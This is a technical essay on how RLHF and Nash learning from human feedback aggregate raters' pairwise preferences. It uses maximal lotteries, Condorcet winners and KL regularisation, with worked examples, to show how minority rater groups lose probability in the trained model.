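# How maximal lotteries and Nash preference training treat minority rater groups

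## Pairwise preferences, Condorcet winners and maximal lotteries

In the last stage of training a large language model, developers usually have people compare its responses. These raters (also called annotators, evaluators or labelers) read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers collect many such choices and adjust the model to give more answers of the kind raters picked. The best-known form of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

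Raters often disagree for reasons other than carelessness, yet developers train one model on their comparisons. Training therefore involves a rule that determines how much each rater's preferences count. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has long studied such rules. One of them, the maximal lottery, gives each option a probability instead of picking a single winner. A family of training methods, of which Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is the best known, aims to implement this rule. This matters for pluralistic alignment, the aim of building AI systems that serve people with differing values and preferences, because the maximal lottery is a majority rule and some raters are outvoted.

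### Five raters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank the colours red (R), green (G) and blue (B). Two of them rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

The preference probability P(y≻y′) is the share of raters who prefer response y to response y′. Each cell below gives the share who prefer the row colour to the column colour.

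| | over R | over G | over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 100% | 40% |
| G | 0% | – | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% | – |

The margin M(y,y′) is P(y≻y′) minus P(y′≻y), so it runs from −1 to +1 and equals zero when the raters split evenly.

| | against R | against G | against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| G | −1.0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Three of the five raters (60%) prefer blue to red, and three of the five prefer blue to green. Blue is therefore the Condorcet winner, the response that a majority prefers to each other response in a one-on-one comparison. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued for this standard in the eighteenth century.

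Condorcet's rival Jean-Charles de Borda proposed adding up each option's votes across all the pairwise contests instead. Red collects seven votes, because all five raters prefer it to green and two prefer it to blue. Blue collects six and green two. The Borda score of a response can also be written as the probability that a rater prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate response. When the draw is from the other two colours, this is 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. Blue therefore wins under Condorcet's rule and red under Borda's, from the same five rankings. Red benefits under Borda's rule because no rater ranks it last, while two rank blue last.

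### How comparisons train a model

In standard RLHF, developers first use the comparisons to fit a reward model r, which gives each response to a prompt a single score. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater picks y over y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, and a response that scores one point higher than another is picked about 73% of the time. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predicted choices match the recorded ones as closely as one score per response allows. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning updates make high-scoring responses more likely.

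A single score per response cannot accurately describe the five raters' preferences. If every pair of colours comes up equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives red a score of about 1.55, blue about 1.24 and green 0. These scores predict that 58% of raters prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. The error comes from red's unanimous win over green, which raises red's score and therefore its predicted share against blue. A language model trained to maximise these scores moves towards red. The scores rank the colours red, blue, green, which is also the Borda order. Bradley-Terry scores always rank responses by Borda score when each response can have its own score, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof.

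*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with a preference model, which takes two responses and outputs P(y≻y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Such a model can represent every entry in the first table above. During training, the language model responds to a prompt with y, an opponent responds with y′, and P(y≻y′) is the reward for y. In one version of the algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model before preference training. In another, it approximates an average of the model's past versions. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses no separate opponent. Its algorithm samples several responses from the same model and rewards each by the proportion of the others that it beats.

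The opponent changes as the model changes, and so does the reward for each colour. Suppose the opponent starts by naming the three colours equally often. Red wins 63% of its contests (counting red against red as an even chance), blue 57% and green 30%, so the first updates favour red, just as Borda would, and make green rarer. Red's lead over blue depends on meeting green. It equals 0.5g − 0.1, where g is green's share of the opponent's responses. Whenever g is below a fifth, blue gets a higher reward than red, however the other responses divide between red and blue.

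Munos and colleagues state the goal as

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π≻π′).

Here π is a policy, meaning the probabilities with which a model gives its possible responses, and P(π≻π′) is the chance that a rater prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The player who chooses π receives P(π≻π′), and the player who chooses π′ receives 1 − P(π≻π′). If both play π*, neither can do better by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium, which gives the method its name.

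With either approach, developers also add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference policy μ, which is the model before preference training. The regularisation strength τ is the weight of this penalty. The link between NLHF and maximal lotteries is exact when τ is zero.

### The maximal lottery

A lottery over responses is a probability distribution, such as "blue 70%, red 30%". The expected margin of lottery p over lottery q is the average margin between a response drawn from p and one drawn from q, which is Σ p(y) M(y,y′) q(y′), summed over all pairs of responses. A lottery p is maximal if its expected margin over every lottery q is at least zero.

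Maximal lotteries are the maximin strategies of a two-player game that voting theorists call the margin game. Each player chooses a lottery, and the margin table sets what the row player wins and the column player loses. A maximin strategy is one whose worst-case payoff is as high as possible. Since the game treats both players alike, the most a player can guarantee is to break even on average, so the maximin strategies are the lotteries whose worst-case average payoff is zero. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 therefore guarantees that at least one maximal lottery exists. In almost all cases there is only one, and an odd number of voters with strict rankings ensures this.

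With the five raters, the lottery that always gives blue is maximal because its margin is 0.2 against both red and green and zero against itself. Always giving red is not maximal, since blue beats it by 0.2. An even mix of red and blue also fails, because it loses to blue by 0.1 on average. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all of the maximal lottery's probability, and no other response can do so except when there are exact ties. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the NLHF equilibrium is a single response if and only if a Condorcet winner exists.

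Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose Ana ranks red over blue over green, Bob ranks green over red over blue, and Carla ranks blue over green over red. Two raters prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of one third. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same three raters should give the colours equal scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that randomness in training will push one colour slightly ahead, and the language model will then settle on that colour arbitrarily.

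Germain Kreweras described the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn, who arrived at it independently, studied it in more detail in 1984. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it or close variants. Kreweras considered only which side won each contest, so a 51% majority counted as much as a 99% one, whereas the definition above uses the size of the margin. The two versions can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner. In machine learning, the rule reappeared as the "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015). In a dueling-bandits problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which of them wins, and tries to find the best one. The motivating case was web search, where users' comparisons are more reliable than their absolute ratings. Swamy and colleagues call the same rule the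 "minimax winner". *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applies it to ranking AI agents, treating the test tasks as voters.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that when no rater is indifferent, the equilibrium of the NLHF game is the maximal lottery. In that case P(y≻y′) = (1 + M(y,y′))/2, so each payoff in the NLHF game is half the corresponding payoff in the margin game, plus one half. Applying this change to every payoff cannot change which strategy has the best worst case, so the NLHF game has the same equilibrium as the margin game, which is the maximal lottery.

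Raters who have to choose a response cannot record that they are indifferent. The correct payoff is P(y≻y′) plus half the share of raters who are indifferent between y and y′, but the data contain only the share who selected y. The two quantities are equal if indifferent raters choose each response with equal probability, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters prefer a to b, 30 prefer b to a, and 30 are indifferent. If the indifferent raters choose at random, a gets about 55 selections and wins. If they all choose the response at the top of the screen, and b is always at the top, b gets 60 selections and the trained model outputs b. Shuffling the order of the two responses, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend, removes this particular bias.

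The result that NLHF produces maximal lotteries is also narrow in scope, because Halpern and colleagues state it only for a fixed prompt, a finite set of candidate responses and no regularisation. A language model can give a practically unlimited number of responses, and no developer trains on all of them.

### Which minority, and a majority of whom

In the colour example, the minority is the two raters who prefer red to blue. The theorems need only this sense of the word, meaning the losing side of one comparison on one prompt. We can't infer from it who these raters are, and they may well be in the majority on the next prompt.

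People who worry about whom AI systems leave out more often have a demographic group in mind, such as the speakers of a language or the residents of a region. Members of such a group can be on the winning side of a vote, on the losing side, or evenly split. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses votes comparing AI models to measure how often two randomly drawn groups of voters disagree about which of two models is better. For example, Opus 4 Thinking is stronger overall than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but non-English groups show a substantially greater preference for the Gemini model. Pooled rankings and pooled maximal lotteries both hide that difference.

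A persistent minority is a group that loses on most prompts, whether or not it has any demographic label. Such a group can fairly be called shut out, but preference probabilities cannot detect it. If five raters split three to two on each of a hundred prompts, the same two might lose every time, so that three raters get the response they want on all hundred prompts and two get it on none. Or the losing pair might rotate evenly, so that everyone gets their preferred response on sixty. The preference probabilities are identical in the two cases because they record how many raters preferred a response but not which ones, so NLHF would train the same model. If the model can tailor its answer to each prompt, the objective also treats each prompt separately, and a rater who lost on the last ninety-nine gets no extra weight on the hundredth.

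A lottery spreads the wins around when the preferences among options contain a cycle, but with a fixed three-to-two split, two raters out of five are unhappy every time. Swamy and colleagues use an example with a cycle, and they claim too much when they write that randomising means never choosing a solution that leaves a significant portion of the population "consistently unhappy".

The majority here is a majority of raters, who may differ from the people who use the model. Halpern and colleagues say that a learned preference model must generalize correctly from sampled annotators to the broader population of users, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues warn that without a representative sample developers could align models to the wrong set of values. Under majority rule, a small sampling error can reverse the result. Suppose that 55% of users prefer red to blue. Five randomly recruited raters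 will still show a majority for blue about 41% of the time, and the maximal lottery over those two colours then puts all its probability on blue. Hiring thousands of raters makes such errors rare, but it doesn't correct skewed recruitment. The comparisons also don't always come from people. Munos and colleagues suggest initializing the preference model with a language model's own judgments of which response is better, then refining it on human data.

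## Proofs that a bare majority takes all the probability, and their limits

The maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner all of the probability, and the proof takes a few lines. Let c be the Condorcet winner, so that M(c,y) is positive for every other response y. Take any lottery q that sometimes gives something other than c, and compare it with the lottery that always gives c. When q draws c, the margin is zero. When q draws another response y, the margin is M(y,c), which is negative. The expected margin of q is therefore

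−Σ q(y) M(c,y), summed over every y other than c,

which is below zero. A maximal lottery never has a negative expected margin against any lottery, so q is not maximal. Always giving c is maximal, because c's margin against each response is zero or more, and so is any average of those margins.

The same reasoning excludes a mix of two responses. Suppose a lottery splits its probability between x and y, and a majority prefers x to y. Against a lottery that always picks x, it breaks even when it draws x and loses when it draws y, so it is not maximal. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, by Kaizhao Liu and colleagues, notes that without exact ties a mixed equilibrium contains at least three responses. If a prompt has two possible answers and the raters form two camps, the larger camp gets its answer every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues write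 that when there is debate among a few options, maximal lotteries return a distribution over them, but this requires the majority preferences to form a cycle, and a close vote is not enough.

### Thin and wide majorities

The proof uses only the sign of each margin. With two responses, a gets all the probability if more than 50% of raters prefer it to b, and none if fewer than 50% do. It therefore gets all the probability whether 50.1% of raters prefer it (a margin of 0.002) or 99% do (a margin of 0.98). At exactly 50%, every lottery over a and b is maximal.

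If 1,001 raters split 501 to 500, one rater changing their mind moves all of the probability from one response to the other. Changing how much weight each group of raters gets can have the same effect. Voting theorists tend to count this decisiveness as a virtue. Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that whenever several lotteries are maximal, adding any one voter with a strict ranking leaves exactly one maximal lottery. That is useful in an election that has to fill one seat, but it is harder to see why one rater in a thousand should settle what a model answers every time, when the model could easily vary its answers.

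The size of the majority affects how quickly the losing response disappears. In *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, Brandl and Brandt (2021) describe an urn of balls, each labelled with one option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls, relabels the one she likes less to match the other, and puts both back. Occasionally, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label, so that no option vanishes for good. They prove that if there are enough balls and random relabelling is rare enough, the distribution of winning options comes close to a maximal lottery.

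Suppose the urn holds N balls and a share p of them carry the label a, while the rest carry b. Leaving out the random relabelling, the transition probabilities in their model give an expected change in p of

2p(1 − p) M(a,b) / N

per round. A 99% majority therefore pushes the urn towards a 490 times as fast as a 50.1% majority does, and in a large enough urn both end with a on almost every ball. Nobody ignores the minority along the way. Whenever a minority voter draws an a and a b, she turns the a into a b, but majority voters do the reverse more often. Language model training resembles this process loosely, and stopping it early or adding regularisation leaves some of the minority's response in place.

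An outvoted rater can't improve the result by misreporting her preferences either. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018) prove this in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* for a rater who prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give her the response she ranks higher. With strict rankings, the Condorcet winner c beats every other response by at least one vote, and one rater can shift any margin by at most two votes. She already votes for the responses she likes better than c, so lying can't help them, and each still loses to c by at least one vote. For a response she likes less than c, her lie can at most turn a one-vote loss to c into a one-vote win. The new lottery must at least break even against c, so it has to give the responses she likes less at least as much probability as those she likes better, and she gains nothing by that measure. The theorem covers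 one rater at a time and needs a Condorcet winner. If no response at least ties with every other, the same paper proves that some rater can gain by misreporting whenever every possible ranking has at least one supporter.

### A winner that few raters rank first

A response can win every comparison even if few raters rank it first. Suppose 40% of raters rank three responses to a political question in the order L, C, R, while 35% rank them R, C, L and 25% rank them C, L, R. The table gives the share of raters who prefer the row response to the column response.

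| | over L | over C | over R |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | – | 40% | 65% |
| C | 60% | – | 65% |
| R | 35% | 35% | – |

C is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery gives it all the probability, although only the smallest group ranks it first. The 35% and 25% groups form the majority that prefers C to L, and the 40% and 25% groups form the majority that prefers C to R. Neither majority is a bloc that wins every contest. Three quarters of the raters get their second choice, and nobody gets their last choice.

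The 35% who favour R get this result because C is among the candidates. If the comparisons had covered only L and R, L would have won by 65% to 35% and received all the probability, and those raters would have had their last choice every time.

The protection ends once one camp passes half. Suppose 49% rank the responses L, C, R, another 49% rank them R, C, L, and 2% rank them C, L, R. C beats each rival by 51% to 49% and gets all the probability, with 2% of first places. Now let those 2% adopt the first group's ranking. L beats both rivals by 51% to 49%, and the 49% who favour R always get the response they like least, even though no rater ranks C last. A majority that agrees on its favourite has no need to compromise, and the maximal lottery never makes it do so. (Rankings also don't record how much the raters mind getting C, which matters for any judgment of whether C is the better outcome.)

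### What a cycle gives to the minority

When there are no ties and no response beats all the others, the maximal lottery has to mix. The simplest case is the one with Ana, Bob and Carla, in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two raters to one. Every winning margin is one third. Let r, b and g be the probabilities of the three colours. A maximal lottery must at least break even against each colour:

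- against red, (g − b)/3 ≥ 0
- against blue, (r − g)/3 ≥ 0
- against green, (b − r)/3 ≥ 0

So g is at least b, b is at least r, and r is at least g, which is possible only if all three are equal. Each rater gets her favourite a third of the time and her least favourite a third of the time.

In any three-way cycle, each option gets a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so unequal margins give unequal shares. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give an example with five voters, in which two rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. Option a beats b by one vote, b beats c by three, and c beats a by one. The maximal lottery gives a three fifths of the probability and gives b and c one fifth each. Since b beats c by three votes but loses to a by only one, the lottery must give a three times the probability of c to break even against b. As many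 voters rank b first as rank a first, yet b gets a third of a's probability. Under the older version of the rule, which counts only who won each contest, each option gets one third.

A cycle doesn't guarantee each group a share in proportion to its size, and a group's first choice can still get no probability. Suppose that 30% of raters have Ana's ranking, 30% have Bob's and 30% have Carla's. The other 10% put yellow first, then red, blue and green, while everyone else puts yellow last. Red now beats blue with 70%, blue beats green with 70%, green beats red with 60%, and yellow loses every contest 90 to 10. The maximal lottery gives red 40%, green 40%, blue 20% and yellow zero. Without the 10%, red, green and blue would each get a third, so these raters' votes raise the probability of green, the colour they like least.

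Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this exclusion. If there are no ties, the responses sort into tiers. Each tier is either a single response or a set that forms a cycle, and every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one. Only responses in the top tier can receive any probability, and some of those may receive none. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle. The equilibrium gives three of them a third each and the fourth nothing, although two thirds of raters prefer the fourth to one of those three. They concede that equilibria may overlook certain preferences and call for better methods.

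The set of candidates can matter as much as the raters. If red and blue are the only options, Ana and Bob prefer red, and Carla's favourite, blue, gets zero. If green is added and nobody's view of red and blue changes, the cycle gives blue a third. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) uses this pattern to prove that the maximal lottery is not "regular", meaning that adding an option can raise the probability of an existing one. For a language model, this suggests that the minority's share on a prompt can depend on which other responses came up during training.

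Near-copies don't have this effect. If several options compare in the same way with every other option, as paraphrases of one answer might, they split the probability that one of them would have received alone, and the other options' probabilities don't change. Composition-consistency, one of the two properties that Brandl and colleagues use to characterise the rule, guarantees this. So neither a minority nor a majority can gain probability by having its answer appear in twenty wordings.

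Composition-consistency also implies that a lottery can mix and still give a minority's preferred answer no probability. Suppose 60% of raters prefer each of three versions of answer A to answer B, and 40% prefer B to all three. If majority preferences among the three versions form a cycle, there is no Condorcet winner, and the lottery mixes among the versions of A and gives B zero probability. A model trained to this equilibrium would look varied if we counted distinct responses, but it would never give 40% of the raters the answer they wanted.

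### How often there is no winner

Estimates of how often a Condorcet winner fails to exist depend heavily on what one assumes about preferences.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues ran simulations in which every division of raters among these rankings was equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. A more common assumption, impartial culture, is that each rater picks a ranking independently, with all rankings equally probable. Brandl and colleagues cite a 1973 result that, under this assumption, a Condorcet winner exists with a probability of at least 63% when there are seven options. They call the assumption highly unrealistic and cite work arguing that it makes winners look rarer than they are. In simulations with 15 voters and a spatial model, in which voters typically prefer options closer to their own position, a winner exists 98% of the time with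 three options and 59% with 50.

Real elections usually have a Condorcet winner. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley reviewed 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009 and concluded that Condorcet's paradox, in which a cycle of majority preferences leaves no such winner, "probably is not a widespread phenomenon". Brandl and colleagues infer that maximal lotteries randomise only in this less likely case. That may not hold for language models, which can produce any number of responses to a prompt, whereas elections have a handful of candidates.

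Liu and colleagues study that situation by fixing the number of raters and letting the number of responses n grow. They use the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and a rater builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probability proportional to weight among those remaining. Equal weights give impartial culture. If the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds and there are at least three raters, the probability of a cycle among the responses approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

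A cycle alone doesn't force the lottery to mix. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53%, and the fourth takes all the probability. But the probability that a Condorcet winner exists also falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like n^(−1/2) with three raters, n^(−2/3) with five and n^(−1) with any even number. With three raters, a hundred times as many responses makes a winner roughly ten times rarer. The constants in the upper bound are so large that, with three raters and a million equally good responses, the bound still exceeds one and so excludes nothing. The rate is better supported, since their simulations with three to six raters and 100 to 400 responses match it closely.

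They conclude from this that NLHF can preserve minority preferences without explicit regularisation. The mathematics is sound, but it is weak evidence about minorities because the Luce model contains no groups. Each rater draws independently from the same distribution, so disagreement is random variation around shared weights. If more than half of the raters share one ranking, their favourite is a Condorcet winner however many responses there are. Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to cover some raters with arbitrary preferences, but only if these raters make up less than half of the total. The bounds on the weights also rule out a response that is overwhelmingly better than the rest, such as the correct answer to an arithmetic question.

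The number of responses that get any probability is also small. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated odd numbers of voters under impartial anonymous culture, which treats every possible tally of rankings as equally likely. With up to 21 options, an average of fewer than four received positive probability. Liu and colleagues caution that raters usually rank only a few responses and that training stops before it converges, so their limits apply only roughly in practice.

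### The same raters over many prompts

If the same three of five raters agree on every prompt, the other two lose every time. If the majority is made up of different raters on different prompts, even more raters can end up dissatisfied. Suppose five raters answer yes or no to three prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | no | 1 |
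| Rater 3 | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Rater 4 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Rater 5 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

Yes wins each prompt three to two, so the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. Raters 1, 2 and 3, a majority of the five, each lose on two of the three prompts, even though a majority decided every prompt. This is Anscombe's paradox, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976.

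The paradox cannot occur if the winning side averages at least 75% of the raters. If the winning side averages a share s of the raters, then the average rater wins on a share s of the prompts. Suppose a fraction f of raters win on fewer than half of the prompts. Their average share of wins is below one half and everyone else's is at most one, so s < f/2 + (1 − f), which means that f < 2(1 − s). When s is at least 75%, f is below one half, so a majority of raters cannot lose on most prompts. This does not protect a persistent minority, because with 75% majorities the same quarter of the raters can lose on every prompt.

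The outcome also depends on whether raters judge the answers one at a time or as a set. Suppose each rater in the table prefers whichever set of three answers agrees with hers on more prompts. Raters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with "no, no, no" on two of the three prompts, so the five raters would vote three to two to replace the winning answers, "yes, yes, yes", with their opposites. NLHF never makes this comparison, because its objective treats each prompt separately.

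Brandl and colleagues also see repeated decisions as a natural use for maximal lotteries. They suggest that coworkers could use one to decide where to have lunch each day, and they note that each draw is independent of earlier ones and fair in advance, however many times the group votes. But if a fixed majority prefers one restaurant to all the others, the lottery picks that restaurant every day.

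## How much of a minority's preferred response survives regularised training

The proofs that a bare majority's preferred response gets all the probability assume that τ, the regularisation strength, is zero. In practice developers set τ above zero, partly because a preference model is most reliable on responses like those in its training data. This penalises the model for moving away from the reference policy μ, which changes the equilibrium. The probability that the minority's preferred response keeps then depends on τ, the size of the majority, and how often the model gave that response before preference training.

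### The regularised game

Munos and colleagues measure the distance between a policy π and the reference policy with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under μ. Each player in the game pays τ times their own divergence, so the player who chooses π receives

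P(π≻π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, even when exact ties would leave several in the unregularised game. At that equilibrium neither player can gain by moving a little probability from one response to another. Extra probability on y brings in P(y≻π), the chance that a rater prefers y to a response drawn from π, and costs τ log(π(y)/μ(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every response. The gain minus the cost must therefore be equal across responses, and rearranging gives

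π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y≻π)/τ).

Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often but not always. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the NLHF-type algorithms it surveys aim for this equilibrium, so the equilibrium describes the goal of real training better than the maximal lottery does.

With two responses the formula becomes very simple. Let a share p of raters prefer a to b. Then

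- P(a≻π) = ½π(a) + pπ(b)
- P(b≻π) = (1 − p)π(a) + ½π(b)

The first minus the second is (p − ½)(π(a) + π(b)), which is just p − ½ because the two probabilities add up to one. The model's own mix drops out, and the odds of a against b are

π(a)/π(b) = (μ(a)/μ(b)) exp((p − ½)/τ).

If the reference policy gives a and b equally often and 60% of raters prefer a, then at regularisation strength τ = 0.25 the trained model gives a about 60% of the time. At τ = 0.1 it gives a about 73% of the time, and at τ = 0.01 more than 99.9%. The share of b, the minority's preferred response, shrinks smoothly as τ falls and reaches zero only in the limit as τ approaches zero.

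Regularisation also makes the size of the majority matter again. Suppose the 1,001 raters split 501 to 500 and one of the 501 changes their mind. In the unregularised game, all the probability moves to the other response. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, only a quarter of a percentage point moves.

With three or more responses, π appears on both sides of the formula, so we have to solve it numerically. In the earlier example of three political answers, 40% of raters rank L first, 35% R and 25% C, and the maximal lottery gives C everything. With an even reference policy and τ = 0.1, C gets about 63%, L 26% and R 11%. The penalty therefore doesn't give a minority's preferred response a share in proportion to the minority's size. R has nearly as many first-choice supporters as L but gets less than half as much probability, because it loses both of its contests by wide margins.

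### The values of τ that developers use

The only NLHF experiments that Munos and colleagues report used much weaker regularisation than most of these examples. They trained a model to summarise posts, tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02, and settled on 0.008. At that value, if the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, a 40% minority's preferred response appears only about four times in a million. It appears at least a tenth of the time only if the majority is smaller than about 51.8%. The equilibrium is therefore close to the maximal lottery except on nearly tied prompts.

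Training may not reach the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). They trained for 10,000 steps, and with τ = 0.008 the bound is about 12.5. With two responses and an even reference policy, the divergence is at most 0.69 before training, so the bound doesn't guarantee any progress. It also applies to an idealised algorithm that stores a separate probability for every response. A neural network trained for a limited time may stop short of the equilibrium and leave the minority's response with more probability than the formula predicts, or it may miss the equilibrium in some other way.

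### What the reference policy already favours

The odds formula multiplies the odds under the reference policy μ by a factor that depends on the raters. If μ leans towards one response, the penalty preserves that lean regardless of which raters prefer that response.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.1 as before, the raters' factor is e, about 2.7. If the minority's response starts at 5%, it ends at about 2%. The majority's response ends at only about 12.5% from the same start, so 60% of the raters get the answer they like less seven times out of eight. The majority's response needs to start at 27% or more to end up ahead.

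Regularisation helps a minority whose preferred answer is already common in the reference policy. A minority whose answer is rare there is at a disadvantage in both the reference policy and the vote. The reference policy comes from pretraining text and example answers, and most of the people who wrote those are not raters. If a group is poorly represented in that material, stronger regularisation hurts the group when it is in the majority and helps it little when it is in the minority.

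The relevant quantity is an answer's total probability across all its wordings. When raters see several wordings as interchangeable, each has the same P(y≻π), so the same formula holds for the sum of their probabilities. The tiny probability of any single sentence under μ does not matter by itself.

The penalty also leaves some probability on responses that nobody wants. If every rater prefers a to b, training raises the odds of a over b by a factor of only exp(1/(2τ)). At τ = 0.1 that is about 148, so with an even reference policy the model still gives the unanimously rejected response about once in 150 times. This may be harmless when the responses are two equally defensible opinions, but it is harmful when the rejected one is dangerous medical advice, so developers have a good reason, unrelated to minorities, to keep τ small.

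### The same penalty with a reward model

For standard RLHF with this penalty, Halpern and colleagues give the resulting policy as π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(βr(y)), where r is the reward model's score and β is the inverse of the penalty's weight, so a large β means weak regularisation. With two responses, a Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly, and the gap between the scores is log(p/(1 − p)). The odds are then

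π(a)/π(b) = (μ(a)/μ(b)) (p/(1 − p))^β.

If μ is even and β = 1, the model's odds equal the raters' odds, so a 60–40 split among raters produces a 60–40 split among responses. Larger values of β exaggerate the majority's share of responses.

Near an even split, a reward model with a given β behaves much like NLHF with τ = 1/(4β), because log(p/(1 − p)) is roughly 4(p − ½). That is why NLHF with τ = 0.25 nearly reproduced the 60–40 split. The table gives the share of responses that go to the majority's answer when μ is even. The last column uses β = 20, which corresponds to the penalty weight of 0.05 that Munos and colleagues chose for their RLHF baseline.

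| Raters who prefer the answer | NLHF, τ = 0.25 | NLHF, τ = 0.1 | NLHF, τ = 0.008 | Bradley-Terry, β = 1 | Bradley-Terry, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 78% | 51% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 73% | >99.9% | 60% | >99.9% |
| 75% | 73% | 92% | >99.9% | 75% | >99.9% |
| 90% | 83% | 98% | >99.9% | 90% | >99.9% |
| 99% | 88% | 99% | >99.9% | 99% | >99.9% |

NLHF payoffs have a ceiling, since no response can win more than 100% of comparisons, while the score gap in a Bradley-Terry model has none. At τ = 0.25, NLHF therefore gives the smallest minorities more than their share: 1% of raters get their answer 12% of the time. No single τ reproduces every split. At the settings the experimenters picked, though, both methods all but remove a 40% minority's answer, and the choice between them matters far less than the strength of the penalty. (This holds for two responses. With more,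 the two methods can favour different winners.)

Developers can also discard the minority's judgments before training starts. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's verdict on each comparison and treat the rest as noise. Training then treats a 51% majority as unanimous. In the NLHF game at τ = 0.1, with an even reference policy, this would raise the majority answer's share of responses from 52% to 99%.

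### Preference collapse and preference matching

The idea that a model should reproduce the raters' split, and that the penalty hinders this, comes from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In their example, 51% of raters prefer one response and the reward model records this perfectly, but maximising the reward with no penalty still leads the language model to give that response every time. They call this loss of the minority's response "preference collapse", and cite earlier findings that language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

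"On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF" aims for a "preference matching" policy, in which the probability π(y) of a response is proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is its reward. The paper shows that training with the usual KL penalty doesn't produce this policy, even with a perfect reward model, because the reference policy's biases carry over into the result. It argues that stopping training early doesn't fix this, since the policy that training converges to is biased.

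They then work out which penalty does lead to the target. If the model maximises the average of r(y) + R(π(y)), where R is some function of its own probabilities, the optimum is the matching policy for all scores only when R is −log π(y), apart from terms that have no effect on the optimum. Averaged over the policy's responses, this is its entropy, a measure of how spread out its answers are, and its weight must be exactly one. The only differences from the usual penalty are that μ disappears and developers can no longer tune the weight. An ordinary KL penalty with a uniform μ and β = 1 gives the same result.

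When Xiao and colleagues removed μ and trained a small language model, OPT-1.3B, it stopped producing readable text. Its perplexity, which is low for natural text, was about 2,344, against about 7 with the usual penalty. The damage to the larger Llama-2-7B was slight, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an entropy term leaves too much probability on meaningless strings, because nearly all possible strings are meaningless and a reward model's scores for them are unreliable. Their remedy keeps the entropy term for responses that resemble natural language and heavily penalises all others.

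With that change, the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's target fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These are reductions of 29% and 41%, so most of the gap remained. The figures measure distance from a reward model, and nobody compared the answers with how actual people's preferences were split.

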